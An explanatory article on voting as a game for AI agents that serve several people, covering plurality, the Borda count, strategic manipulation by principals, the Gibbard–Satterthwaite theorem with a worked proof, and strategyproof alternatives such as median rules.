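# Voting as a game: mechanism design for an AI agent that serves several people

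## What does it mean to treat a vote as a game?

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how to write the rules of a collective decision when participants have private information, above all about what they want, and may misstate it to get their way. Voting is one of its oldest subjects, and it now also covers AI agents, software that plans and acts on someone's behalf, because a single agent often works for several people. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, gives the example of an assistant that helps a family plan a vacation. The family will take one trip, but its members want different ones, so the assistant has to combine their wishes.

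Economists call a person on whose behalf an agent acts a *principal*. Current language models mostly learn from data with one principal in it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace this partly to the format of the data, which has a single "user" role, so that requests from two people have to share one slot. They write the problem with several principals as a sum. Each principal i has a utility function Uᵢ, which gives a number for how well an action a serves that person, and a weight wᵢ for how much that person counts. The agent looks for the action a that makes

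w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

as large as possible, after a policy on authority and confidentiality has ruled some actions out.

Yang and colleagues then tested 26 models on office tasks of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in following instructions fell from 94.2% when the users' requests agreed to 86.8% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3, the best of the 26 at scheduling a meeting, still failed in about one case in five. In both tests, the models failed to apply a policy that the testers had fixed in advance, including its weights and utilities. The study leaves preference aggregation in general to future work. Its meeting test also accepts any time that fits participants' stated availability, so it would not detect a participant who invented a clash to get a better slot.

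Outside a benchmark, an agent has to ask its principals for their utilities or infer them from behaviour, and each principal can choose what to answer. With a single principal this matters little, since person and agent want the same thing. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study games in which one robot assists N humans. The robot maximises an aggregate of everyone's payoffs while each human maximises only her own, so they no longer fully cooperate, and a human may do better by misrepresenting her preferences. In an earlier paper of the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note that voting is a special case of this set-up in which the environment doesn't change and the humans act only by choosing among options, though each human also collects an immediate reward from the option she votes for. Results about elections therefore bear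 on AI systems that learn from people's feedback, even when no formal vote takes place.

A game in the technical sense has players, a set of actions open to each player, and a rule that turns those actions into an outcome the players care about. In a vote, the principals are the players, the ballots they could submit are their actions, and the counting rule determines the outcome.

### Preferences and voting rules

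An *option* is one of the outcomes the group or its agent can choose. Preferences over options can be ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal preferences rank the options, such as A first, then B, then C. Cardinal preferences assign each option a utility, showing how much better one is than another. If two people prefer A to B, but one only slightly prefers A and the other would be miserable with B, they have the same ranking but very different utilities.

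A *preference profile* is the list of every principal's preferences. A *voting rule* is a function from the submitted ballots to a chosen option, or to a lottery over options. The ballots may not match the profile, because a principal can submit a ballot that doesn't reflect their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* distinguishes sincere voters, who submit the ballot that best reflects their opinion, from strategic voters, who submit the ballot they expect to lead to the outcome they most want, given what they know about the other voters.

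Under *plurality*, each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Under the *Borda count*, voters rank all the options. With m options, a first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place, and the option with the highest total wins. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Some sets of rankings produce none, because majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

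These ideas can point in three directions at once even when everyone is sincere. The encyclopedia's opening example has 21 voters and four options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Plurality elects A, with 8 first places against 7 for B and 6 for C, although 13 of the 21 voters put A last. The Borda count elects B, with 44 points to 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D. The Condorcet winner is C, which beats B by 11 to 10, A by 13 to 8 and D by 14 to 7. The arguments for B and C go back to Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and theorists still disagree about which should win.

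With cardinal preferences, we can also judge an outcome by its *social welfare*, which here means the sum or average of the principals' utilities. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues call this the utilitarian criterion and compare it with an egalitarian one, which counts only the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose one option gives two principals utilities of 10 and 0, and another gives them 4 each. The utilitarian criterion favours the first option (10 against 8) and the egalitarian criterion favours the second (4 against 0). Adding utilities also assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's. In part of their analysis, Fickinger and colleagues get a common scale by assuming that each person's utilities sum to 1. This simplifies the mathematics but is hard to check in a real family.

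### Choosing the outcome and choosing the rules

*Social choice theory* is the study of which outcome is best, given everybody's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field from Condorcet and Borda, through Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) in the nineteenth century, to Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black in the twentieth. The dispute over the 21 voters is a social choice dispute because both sides take the rankings as known and argue about what follows from them.

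*Mechanism design* looks for rules that produce the desired outcome even when preferences are private. According to the Nobel Prize press release on the economics award to Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, the theory accounts for individuals' incentives and private information, and has helped economists identify voting procedures, among other things. A *mechanism* is any set of permitted actions together with a rule that maps the actions taken to an outcome. A voting rule is a mechanism whose permitted actions are ballots.

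In his prize lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) shows the difference with two energy consumers, Alice and Bob. An authority must pick one fuel for both. Their rankings of the fuels depend on the state of the world. They care mostly about the present in state 1 and mostly about the future in state 2.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
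| Bob | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

The authority wants Alice and Bob each to get a first or second choice, so the right social choice is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. But the authority doesn't know which state it is in, while Alice and Bob do.

The obvious procedure is to ask Alice and Bob which state it is. The authority picks oil if both report state 1, picks gas if both report state 2, and flips a coin if the reports differ. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2. Bob prefers oil to gas in both states, so he always reports state 1. The authority therefore flips the coin every time and gets the right fuel half the time.

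Maskin's alternative never asks about the state. Alice chooses Top or Bottom, Bob chooses Left or Right at the same moment, and the pair of choices fixes the fuel:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does. If she plays Top, he prefers oil to coal, and if she plays Bottom, he prefers nuclear to gas. An action that is at least as good for a player as any other, whatever the other players do, is a *dominant strategy*. Alice has none in state 1, because Top is better for her against Left and Bottom is better against Right. But she can see that Bob will play Left, so she plays Top, and the outcome is oil. The pair (Top, Left) is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The roles reverse in state 2, where Bottom is dominant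 for Alice, Bob responds with Right, and the outcome is gas. The authority reaches its goal in both states without knowing which one it is in.

This works partly because Alice knows Bob's ranking and trusts him to act on it. Principals who share an AI agent may know little about one another, so they have reason to want a *strategyproof* mechanism, in which reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy for everyone. Each principal can then decide what to report without predicting what the others will do. But with three or more possible outcomes, no deterministic voting rule is strategyproof unless one voter dictates the result.

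When designers want dominant strategies, they lose nothing by considering only mechanisms that ask for preferences directly, rather than cleverer games like Maskin's. This result is known as the revelation principle, and the online textbook at artint.info explains it with a program. Suppose a mechanism gives every player a dominant strategy. A program could take a player's true preferences and play that strategy for her. The program and the old mechanism together form a new mechanism in which honesty is dominant, because the program already does any lying that would have benefited the player.

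### Seven principals and one assistant

Seven colleagues share an AI assistant that has to pick one of three options, A, B or C. The assistant breaks ties alphabetically. Their true preferences are:

| Principals | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 ("A voters") | A, B, C |
| 3 ("B voters") | B, A, C |
| 1 ("C voter") | C, B, A |

B is the Condorcet winner. It beats A by 4 to 3, because the C voter sides with the B voters, and it beats C by 6 to 1.

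Suppose the assistant uses plurality. If all seven people vote sincerely, A and B get 3 votes each, C gets 1, and the tie-break selects A. That is the C voter's worst outcome. If she votes for B instead, B wins by 4 to 3. This is *manipulation*, which means submitting a false report to get an outcome one prefers. It is a mild lie, familiar from elections in which supporters of a small party vote for their second choice. Here B is also the Condorcet winner, so a manipulated result can be better for the majority than an honest one.

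If the assistant instead uses the Borda count, with 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, sincere ballots give A 9 points (three first places and three second places), B 10 points (three first and four second) and C 2 points. B wins, and the C voter no longer has any reason to abandon C, since she cannot get C elected and already has her second choice. The A voters now have a reason to vote insincerely. If one of them moves B from second place to last and submits A, C, B, then B loses a point, C gains one, and A and B tie at 9, which elects A on the tie-break.

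If a B voter expects this, they can likewise put A last. That takes a point from A and makes B the winner again, which gives a second A voter a reason to put B last. The table shows the exchange through to its end.

| Ballots that put the rival last | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 10 | 2 | B |
| 1 A voter | 9 | 9 | 3 | A |
| 1 A voter, 1 B voter | 8 | 9 | 4 | B |
| 2 A voters, 1 B voter | 8 | 8 | 5 | A |
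| 2 A voters, 2 B voters | 7 | 8 | 6 | B |
| 3 A voters, 2 B voters | 7 | 7 | 7 | A |
| all 3 A voters, all 3 B voters | 6 | 7 | 8 | C |

Each of the first five lies changes the winner in the liar's favour. Meanwhile, both camps give C points that they think will do no harm. If all six A and B voters rank their rival last, C's score rises from 2 to 8 and it wins, with B on 7 and A on 6, although six of the seven principals like C least.

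The ballots that elect C are not a Nash equilibrium, because any one of the six A and B voters could get a better result by changing their ballot alone. If one A voter goes back to the honest ballot A, B, C, then B rises to 8 and C falls to 7, so B wins and that voter gets his second choice instead of his last. If one B voter goes back to B, A, C instead, all three options tie at 7 and the tie-break elects A, her second choice. A group that could see the tally and revise its ballots would do so at once. Seven people who vote once, at the same time and without talking, could still cast these ballots if each of the six expects most of the others to be honest.

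The honest profile is not an equilibrium either, as the first lie in the table shows. There is an equilibrium one ballot away from the disaster: two A voters and all three B voters put their rival last, while the third A voter and the C voter are honest. B wins with 8 points, against 7 for C and 6 for A. The B voters already have their favourite. No A voter can get A elected, because A already gets full points from all three of them and still trails. The C voter could lower B to 7 only by giving the point to A, and A, the C voter's last choice, would then win the three-way tie. Nobody can gain by changing their ballot alone. B also wins when everyone is honest, but here five of the seven ballots are false. An assistant that read them as sincere would conclude that five of its principals prefer C to their true second choice.

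In the same example, an A voter has no dominant strategy under the Borda count. If the other six voters are honest, he can get A elected only by ranking A, C, B. But if the other two A voters and the three B voters all rank their rival last, that ballot elects C, while an honest ballot would elect B, his second choice. His best ballot therefore depends on how he expects the others to vote, which he wouldn't need to predict under a strategyproof rule.

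We can't tell from the rankings alone whether the first A voter's lie harms the group. Suppose the principals could score the options from 0 to 10, and that the A voters give A 10 and B only 1, while the B voters give B 10 and A 9. These six people give A 57 points and B 33, and the C voter's scores can't close the 24-point gap. The honest Borda count still picks B, so the lie that makes A win raises social welfare. If the A voters only slightly preferred A to B and the B voters strongly preferred B to A, the same lie would lower it.

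It may then seem that the assistant should ask for utilities from the start and maximise the sum. The artint.info textbook tries this on a meeting scheduler with three users:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Bob | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Cory | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 19 | 16 |

Tuesday is the best day for the group. But if Alice reports 2 for Tuesday when her true utility is 8, Tuesday's total drops to 13 and the scheduler picks Wednesday. Her utility rises from 8 to 10, while the group's true total falls from 19 to 16. Numbers carry more information than rankings, but they give a strategic principal finer control over what to exaggerate.

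A coarser ballot, which asks users only whether they are free on each day, has a different problem. If the scheduler picks the day that suits the most people, a user can claim to be busy on a day she merely dislikes. It is not always clear that this is a lie, because most engagements can be moved if necessary, and people differ in how much inconvenience they will accept before they call themselves unavailable.

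## Can a voting rule always make honesty the best strategy?

In the examples so far, a principal could gain by lying under plurality, under the Borda count, when a scheduler added up reported utilities, and in a simple poll of who is free. When critics raised this complaint with Borda, he replied, "My scheme is intended only for honest men!" (quoted in Shah's lecture slides). A designer who can't count on honest principals would want a rule that doesn't reward lying.

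In a 1961 paper mainly about another problem, the philosopher Michael Dummett and the voting theorist Robin Farquharson called it "unlikely that there is any voting procedure" in which no voter ever gains by voting insincerely. Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, treats this remark as a clear statement of a theorem that was proved later. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published the first proof in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, working independently, published his in 1975.

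### The theorem

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns deterministic voting rules, which take a ranking from each voter and return a single option without using chance. Voters may hold any ranking of the options. An option is reachable if some set of ballots elects it. If at least three options are reachable and the rule is strategyproof, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning it always picks the favourite reachable option of one fixed voter.

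Textbooks state the theorem's condition on options differently. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, requires an option to win whenever everyone ranks it first. Other versions require that every option on the ballot be able to win, but it's enough that three can. A designer therefore can't avoid the theorem by adding options that never win. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that lists ten options but only ever elects A or B.

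Conversely, every dictatorship is strategyproof. The dictator gets her favourite by naming it, and nobody else's ballot has any effect, so no one can gain by lying. With three voters and three options, there are 6 rankings, 216 sets of ballots and 3²¹⁶ deterministic rules, a number with 104 digits. Of the rules that can elect each of the three options, exactly three are strategyproof, one for each possible dictator.

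For the family's travel assistant, this would mean always booking the trip that, say, the mother wants. Everyone could safely tell the assistant the truth, but it would ignore everyone's preferences except hers.

### The link to Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow had proved a similar result in 1951 about procedures that produce a ranking of all the options for the group, rather than a single winner. Salles lists four conditions that one might want such a procedure to meet:

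- It works for any rankings the voters may have.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group's ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B, and not on where they put C. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single voter's preferences always become the group's preferences.

Arrow's theorem is that no procedure meets all four when there are at least two voters and three options.

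The third condition, independence, is the least obvious, and it connects the two theorems. When the seven colleagues in the previous section used the Borda count, one A voter turned B's win into a win for A by moving C from last place to second. He still ranked A above B, and nobody else changed their ranking, so the group's order of A and B changed only because he moved C. This violates independence, and it also shows a voter getting a result he prefers by lying.

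Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's. The proof starts with a strategyproof rule that can elect any option and uses it to build a ranking for the group. To compare A with B, Nisan moves both to the top of every ballot, keeps each voter's order between them, and checks which one the rule elects. The same method ranks every other pair. Nisan shows that these comparisons never form a cycle, follow any unanimous preference, and satisfy independence. By Arrow's theorem, one voter must then dictate the ranking, and therefore the winner.

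### A proof with three options

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a proof that doesn't rely on Arrow's theorem, although almost the same steps also prove that theorem. We start with a strategyproof rule that can elect A, B or C, and we first need two facts about it.

The first is that a winning option keeps winning if no voter moves another option from below it to above it. Suppose A wins, but B would win if one voter changed her ballot while keeping everything she ranked below A below it. If her old ballot ranked B above A, a voter who truly held those preferences would gain by submitting the new ballot. If her old ballot ranked A above B, so does the new one, and a voter who truly held the new preferences would gain by submitting the old ballot. A strategyproof rule allows neither, so A still wins after the change. If several voters change their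 ballots in this way, the same argument applies to each change in turn.

The second fact is that an option wins if everyone ranks it first. Some set of ballots elects A, because A is reachable. If we move A to the top of each of those ballots and put B and C below it in any order, A still wins, because neither B nor C has moved above it on any ballot.

Now suppose the voters are in a fixed order and all submit A, C, B, so A wins. We go through them in order, changing each ballot first to A, B, C and then to B, A, C. The first change can't affect the result, because A stays on top. When B passes A, the winner either stays A or becomes B. (It can't become C, because C is last on both versions of the ballot, so if C won after the change, it would have won before it too.) By the end everyone ranks B first and B wins. So the winner must switch from A to B at some voter, whom we call the pivotal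 voter.

Profiles 1 and 2 in the table are the ballots just before and just after she moves B above A. The other four are steps in the proof that she is a dictator.

| Profile | Earlier voters | Pivotal voter | Later voters | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | A |
| 2 | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, A, C | C, A, B | B |
| 4 | B, C, A | A, B, C | C, A, B | A |
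| 5 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, A, B | A |
| 6 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, B, A | A |

To get from 2 to 3, the earlier and later voters swap A and C. B stays first on the earlier ballots and last on the later ones, so no candidate moves from below B to above it, and B still wins.

From profile 3 to profile 4, the pivotal voter moves A back above B. If C won in profile 4, it would also have won in profile 3, since C is last on her ballot in both, but it didn't. If B won in profile 4, it would also win in profile 1, since no voter moves another candidate above B between profile 4 and profile 1. But A wins in profile 1, so B can't win in profile 4 either, and the winner must be A.

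*From 4 to 5.* The earlier voters and the pivotal voter swap B and C. Nothing passes A, so A still wins.

From profile 5 to profile 6, the later voters move A to last place. C can't win profile 6, because it is first on their ballots in both profiles and so would have won profile 5 too. B can't win either, because everyone in profile 6 prefers C to B. If B did win, the pivotal voter could move C to the top of her ballot and B would still win, since it was already last there. But C would then be first on every ballot and would have to win. So the winner is A.

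In profile 6, A wins even though only the pivotal voter ranks it first and everyone else ranks it last. If the ballots change but she still ranks A first, A can't fall on anyone else's ballot because it is already last there. A therefore wins whenever she ranks it first.

We can repeat this argument for B and for C, and each time we find a voter who gets that option whenever she ranks it first. It must be the same voter each time, because if one voter could force A and another could force B, they could both do so at once, and the rule would have to return two winners. So that voter is a dictator. The same argument works with more than three options.

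We can test the proof on plurality, which we know isn't a dictatorship. With seven voters and an alphabetical tie-break, the pivotal voter is the fourth, who gives B a majority of 4 to 3. The proof implies that A wins in profile 4, but plurality elects B there, with 3 votes for B, 3 for C and 1 for A. So there must be a profitable lie somewhere between profile 4 and profile 1, where A wins. Between profile 4 and profile 1, the three later voters change their rankings from C, A, B to A, C, B. When the first of them switches, B still leads with 3 votes, against 2 each for A and C. When the second switches, A ties with B and wins the tie-break. If that voter's true ranking is C, A, B, she gains by voting for A, her second choice, instead of C.

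There are several other proofs. Demuynck follows one by Arunava Sen, which first shows that with two voters the winner is always the same person's favourite. It then adds voters one at a time by treating two people who submit identical ballots as a single voter. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow (2009) formalised two proofs of Arrow's theorem for a computer to check and derived the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from them. He also discusses gaps in the published literature, but the theorem is not in doubt.

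### Ratings, approval and everything else

Gibbard's 1973 theorem also applies when people, instead of ranking the options, rate them, approve as many as they like, or negotiate over several rounds. It concerns what he called game forms, which are mechanisms in the sense used here. *Allan Gibbard*, Vlek's slides on the paper, restates his definitions. A mechanism is *straightforward* if every player has a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences. A player is a dictator if, for each possible outcome, they have some action that guarantees it. Gibbard proved that a straightforward mechanism with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

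Maskin's fuel game, for example, has four possible outcomes, and neither Alice nor Bob can force any of them alone. By Gibbard's theorem, at least one player must therefore lack a dominant strategy for some preferences, and Alice has none in state 1.

Under approval voting, a voter's best ballot can depend on how others vote. Each voter approves any number of options, and the option with the most approvals wins. Suppose a voter prefers C to B and B to A, there are six other voters, and ties are broken alphabetically. If three of the others approve only A and three approve only B, she should approve B, because C can't win and A would otherwise win the tie with B. If three approve only A and three approve both B and C, she should approve only C. C then wins with 4 approvals, whereas approving B as well would create a tie between B and C that B wins.

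Whether she approves only C or both C and B, her ballot is honest, because she never approves an option while leaving out one she likes more. Approval voting can therefore let her vote without misstating her order of preference, but she still has to guess what the others will do before she can choose between the two ballots. If she rates the options instead, she has the same problem with more numbers to choose from, as Alice showed when she cut her score for Tuesday from 8 to 2.

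### Can a proxy do the lying for you?

The revelation principle from the previous section may seem to solve this problem. If each principal had a proxy, a program that plays the mechanism for her, she would seem to have no need to lie.

The proof is short. Let g be the outcome rule of some mechanism in which everyone always has a dominant strategy. Write sᵢ(Pᵢ) for the dominant action of principal i when her preferences are Pᵢ. Now build a new mechanism that asks for everyone's preferences and returns

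f(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(s₁(P₁), …, sₙ(Pₙ)).

If principal 1 reports honestly, her proxy plays s₁(P₁), which is at least as good for her as any other action, whatever the other proxies do. A false report can only make her proxy play some other action, so she can't gain by lying, and honesty is a dominant strategy in the new mechanism. Nisan describes the new mechanism as simulating the old one's equilibrium strategies.

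This doesn't get around the theorem. When the proxies take rankings, the new mechanism is a strategyproof voting rule, and it can reach every option that the old mechanism could. If some combination of actions led to A under the old mechanism, then A wins under the new one when everyone ranks it first. Replacing those actions one at a time with the ones the proxies would choose keeps A as the outcome, because a dominant action does at least as well for its voter as the action it replaces, and nobody can do better than A. So if three or more options are reachable, the new rule is a dictatorship by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and a similar argument shows that the old mechanism also had a dictator. The revelation principle therefore extends the impossibility from ranked ballots to every kind of mechanism.

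The proxies also need a dominant strategy. An A voter under the Borda count doesn't have one, so neither would his proxy. A proxy could instead look at everybody's reports and work out a good reply. But then each person's report affects how the other proxies behave, which gives that person a new reason to lie.

Suppose three principals vote by plurality through proxies that see all the reports, and that the proxies always elect an option if two people report it as their favourite. The true preferences form a Condorcet cycle:

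| Principal | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First | A, B, C |
| Second | B, C, A |
| Third | C, A, B |

Here no two people share a favourite, so the proxies must choose some other way. Suppose they pick A, the second principal's worst option. If she tells her proxy that her ranking is C, B, A, then two people report C as their favourite and C wins, which she prefers to A. If the proxies had picked B, the third principal could have done the same by reporting A first, and if they had picked C, the first principal could have reported B first. Every option is somebody's last choice, and that person can always get her second choice by lying to her own proxy.

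A weaker form of the revelation principle applies when everyone shares the same probabilities about one another's preferences. Each proxy can then play an equilibrium strategy based on those probabilities and its own principal's report. Honesty is best on average, as long as the others are honest too and the probabilities are right. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns honesty that is best whatever the others do.

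### Tied outcomes

The rules so far always return one option. A rule could instead return a set of tied winners and leave the final choice for later, but John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz showed that this does very little to make honesty the best strategy.

Whether a voter gains from a lie depends on how she compares sets of winners. An optimist judges a set by its best option and a pessimist by its worst. Suppose there are at least three options, the rule treats all voters alike, and each option can win outright on some ballots. If neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by lying, then by the Duggan–Schwartz theorem every voter's favourite must always be among the winners.

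A rule that returns each voter's favourite meets these conditions. For the seven colleagues, it would return A, B and C, and the assistant would still have to choose one. If the assistant chooses alphabetically, the whole procedure is again a deterministic rule with one winner, and the original theorem applies.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- At least three options are reachable. With two, majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote against your favourite can only help the other option. The proof above also needs a third option, since it uses C to rule out B in profile 6.
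- Voters may have any preferences. Excluding a few profiles isn't necessarily enough to escape. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*, consider only profiles in which no option is better than another for everybody. Profile 6 isn't one of them, because everyone there prefers C to B, so Reny's route is closed. But they prove that a strategyproof rule with three reachable options is still a dictatorship. Some stricter limits do allow other rules, for instance when the options lie along a line and each person prefers those nearer to her ideal point.
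- The rule doesn't use chance. Gibbard later proved a separate theorem for rules that turn ranked ballots into a lottery over the options.
- No money changes hands. Nisan presents payments as one way out of the impossibility, because they let a mechanism charge people for their influence on the outcome.
- Voters care only about which option wins. Someone who dislikes lying, or who fears being found out, may be honest under a rule that rewards dishonesty. This was Borda's assumption about his voters.
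- Honesty has to be best whatever the other voters do. Maskin's fuel game reaches the authority's goal because it asks for less, namely a Nash equilibrium between two people who know each other's preferences.

The theorem doesn't assume that the rule treats people equally or respects majorities, so it still applies when a designer gives some principals more weight than others, unless one of them gets enough weight to decide everything.

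### Frequency, difficulty and harm

A rule isn't strategyproof if even one voter can gain by lying in even one profile. Seven people can rank three options in 6⁷ = 279,936 ways, and a rule fails the test whether lying helps a voter in just one of these profiles or in most of them. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often people will have a reason to lie.

It also assumes nothing about what voters know. The C voter in the plurality example gained by switching to B, but she could be sure of this only if she knew that the other six had split evenly between A and B. With a hundred principals and twenty options, finding a lie that helps could take much more information and computation.

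Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, prove that every non-dictatorial rule that can elect each of three or more options sometimes gives a voter a *safe* manipulation, a lie that may help the voter and can't leave them worse off, however many people with the same preferences tell it too. The first A voter's lie under the Borda count is an example. If the B voters and the C voter stay honest, A wins whether one, two or all three A voters put B last. With all three, the scores are 9 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C. But a safe lie can still backfire if people with different preferences also lie. C, the option that six of the seven voters liked least, won only when the B voters retaliated.

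The theorem also doesn't show how much harm a lie does. Among the seven colleagues, one lie made the Condorcet winner win the vote, while another made it lose.

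## Which rules do reward honesty, and what do they cost?

A designer can get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and reward honesty without a dictator by offering only two options, relying on limits to what voters can prefer, charging for influence or using chance, but each method has a drawback.

### Two options

Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, and it stays so if one option needs two thirds of the votes to win, or if some people's votes count double.

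*Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) notes that a majority vote between two options also maximises social welfare when each voter's favourite option has a utility of 1 and the least favourite a utility of 0. With two options, this scaling means everyone cares equally about the result. Without that scaling, the majority can choose the option with the lower total utility. Suppose three people value A at 6 and B at 5, while two people value A at 0 and B at 10. A wins by 3 to 2 and yields a total of 18, when B would have yielded 35. Asking people how much they care would not fix this, because it would give them a reason to exaggerate.

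Somebody also has to choose which two options to vote on. If the seven colleagues' assistant removes C, B beats A by 4 to 3, but if it removes B, A beats C by 6 to 1. If it uses the ballots to decide which option to remove, all three options may be able to win, and then the theorem applies again.

An agent can put several yes-or-no questions to its principals and take a majority vote on each. Stanford's chapter describes a more general method called voting by committees. This method is strategyproof if preferences are *separable*, meaning that whether you want one item doesn't depend on which others the group accepts. But the result may not be *Pareto efficient*, so some other outcome may be better for everyone.

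For example, three flatmates vote on three purchases. Each flatmate would gain 5 from a different purchase and lose 2 from each of the other two. Voting honestly is a dominant strategy for each of them, but all three purchases then fail by 2 votes to 1, and everyone ends up with 0. If they had bought all three, each flatmate would have gained 5 − 2 − 2 = 1.

### Options along a line

Some options have a natural order, such as temperatures, prices or dates. A voter has *single-peaked* preferences over them if she has one ideal point and likes an outcome less the further it lies from that point in either direction. The economist Duncan Black used this idea as early as 1948. *On Voting and Facility Location* (Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, 2015) gives the example of people who share a room and must agree on an air conditioner setting.

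Suppose five people want 18, 19, 21, 22 and 26 degrees. If the thermostat takes the mean of their reports, honest answers give 21.2 degrees. The person who wants 26 can get it by reporting 50, because the five reports then add up to 130. The others can respond with low numbers, and soon you can't tell much from the reports about the temperatures people want.

If the thermostat takes the median instead, it sets the room to 21 degrees and nobody gains by lying. The person who wants 26 can report any number above 21 without changing the median. If he reports 17, the median drops to 19, which is worse for him. The person who wants 21 already has it. Voters on either side of the median can move it only by reporting a number on the other side, which moves it further from what they want.

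In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other deterministic rules have this property. He considered rules that ask each voter only for her ideal point, treat all voters alike, and always choose a point between the lowest and the highest ideal. He showed that every strategyproof rule of this kind adds n − 1 fixed ballots, often called phantom voters, to the n real ones and takes the median of them all. With five people in the room, the designer places four phantoms. If two are at each end of the scale, they cancel out, leaving the ordinary median. If all four are at 20 degrees, the room stays at 20 unless all five people want it warmer or all five want it cooler.

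LeGrand, Roden and Cytron, in *Nonmanipulable collective decision-making for games*, derive one of these rules another way, by starting from the mean and having software adjust the players' reports for them. In their example, three players want to spend 25%, 40% and 70% of a shared resource. The honest mean is 45%, and the third player can raise it to 55% by reporting 100%. If all three keep adjusting their reports to move the mean closer to what they want, they end up reporting 0%, 20% and 100%. The mean is then 40%, and no player can bring it closer to their ideal. Under the rule, players give the software their ideals, and it calculates where the adjustments would end and returns that result.

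In the previous section, proxies that played a voting game for their principals gave those principals new reasons to lie. LeGrand and colleagues report a proof that this doesn't happen in the averaging game. The game has only one equilibrium outcome, and if that outcome is below your ideal, raising your report doesn't change it. Their rule is the same as Moulin's median with phantoms at one third and two thirds of the scale, so it can differ from the ordinary median. If two players want to spend nothing and the third wants to spend everything, the ordinary median is 0%, but this rule gives 33%.

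The seven colleagues' preferences are also single-peaked if we put the options in the order A, B, C, because nobody ranks B last. If the assistant asks each colleague for a favourite, it gets A, A, A, B, B, B, C. The median is B, which is the Condorcet winner. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median favourite is always the Condorcet winner. It beats any option to its left because the median voter and everyone to her right prefer it, and the same argument works for options to its right. The A voters can no longer hurt B by ranking it last, because each voter names only a favourite.

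The median is strategyproof only if preferences are single-peaked. When a family sets a holiday budget, one member may like a cheap trip less than either a proper trip or no trip at all. If the median budget only covers a cheap trip, she may be able to get a result she prefers by asking for a budget of zero.

When every point on the line is available, the median also minimizes total discomfort. At 21 degrees, the five people are 11 degrees away from their ideals in total, compared with 11.2 at the mean. The median does worse when there are only a few options. Suppose an air conditioner can only be set to 18 or 22 degrees. One person wants 22. The other wants just under 20, so she slightly prefers 18. The vote is tied. If the tie-break picks 18, they are about 6 degrees from their ideals in total, compared with about 2 at 22.

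Feldman and colleagues prove that, with fixed options on a line, the median's total distance is never more than three times the smallest possible, and that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee less, even if voters report their exact ideal points. Deterministic rules that use only rankings can't guarantee less either, even if they don't have to be strategyproof. So on a line, an agent that has already decided to ask only for rankings can choose a rule that rewards honesty without weakening its worst-case guarantee.

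Using chance reduces the loss. A coin toss between 18 and 22 degrees gives an expected total of about 4 degrees, which is twice the best. Feldman and colleagues describe a strategyproof lottery, the *spike* mechanism, that guarantees an expected total of at most twice the best for any fixed options on a line. It orders the votes from left to right and draws one, with the highest probabilities near the middle. No strategyproof lottery can guarantee a factor smaller than two.

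### More than one dimension

If the people in the room choose both a temperature and a brightness, the thermostat can take the median of each. This is strategyproof as long as preferences are separable, so that the temperature someone wants doesn't depend on how bright the room is. LeGrand and colleagues extend their own rule in the same way.

Taking the median separately on each dimension fails when the dimensions constrain each other. Suppose three people divide a budget among three projects, and each wants all the money to go to a different one. On each project, one person reports 100% and two report 0%, so the median is 0% for all three and the money goes unspent.

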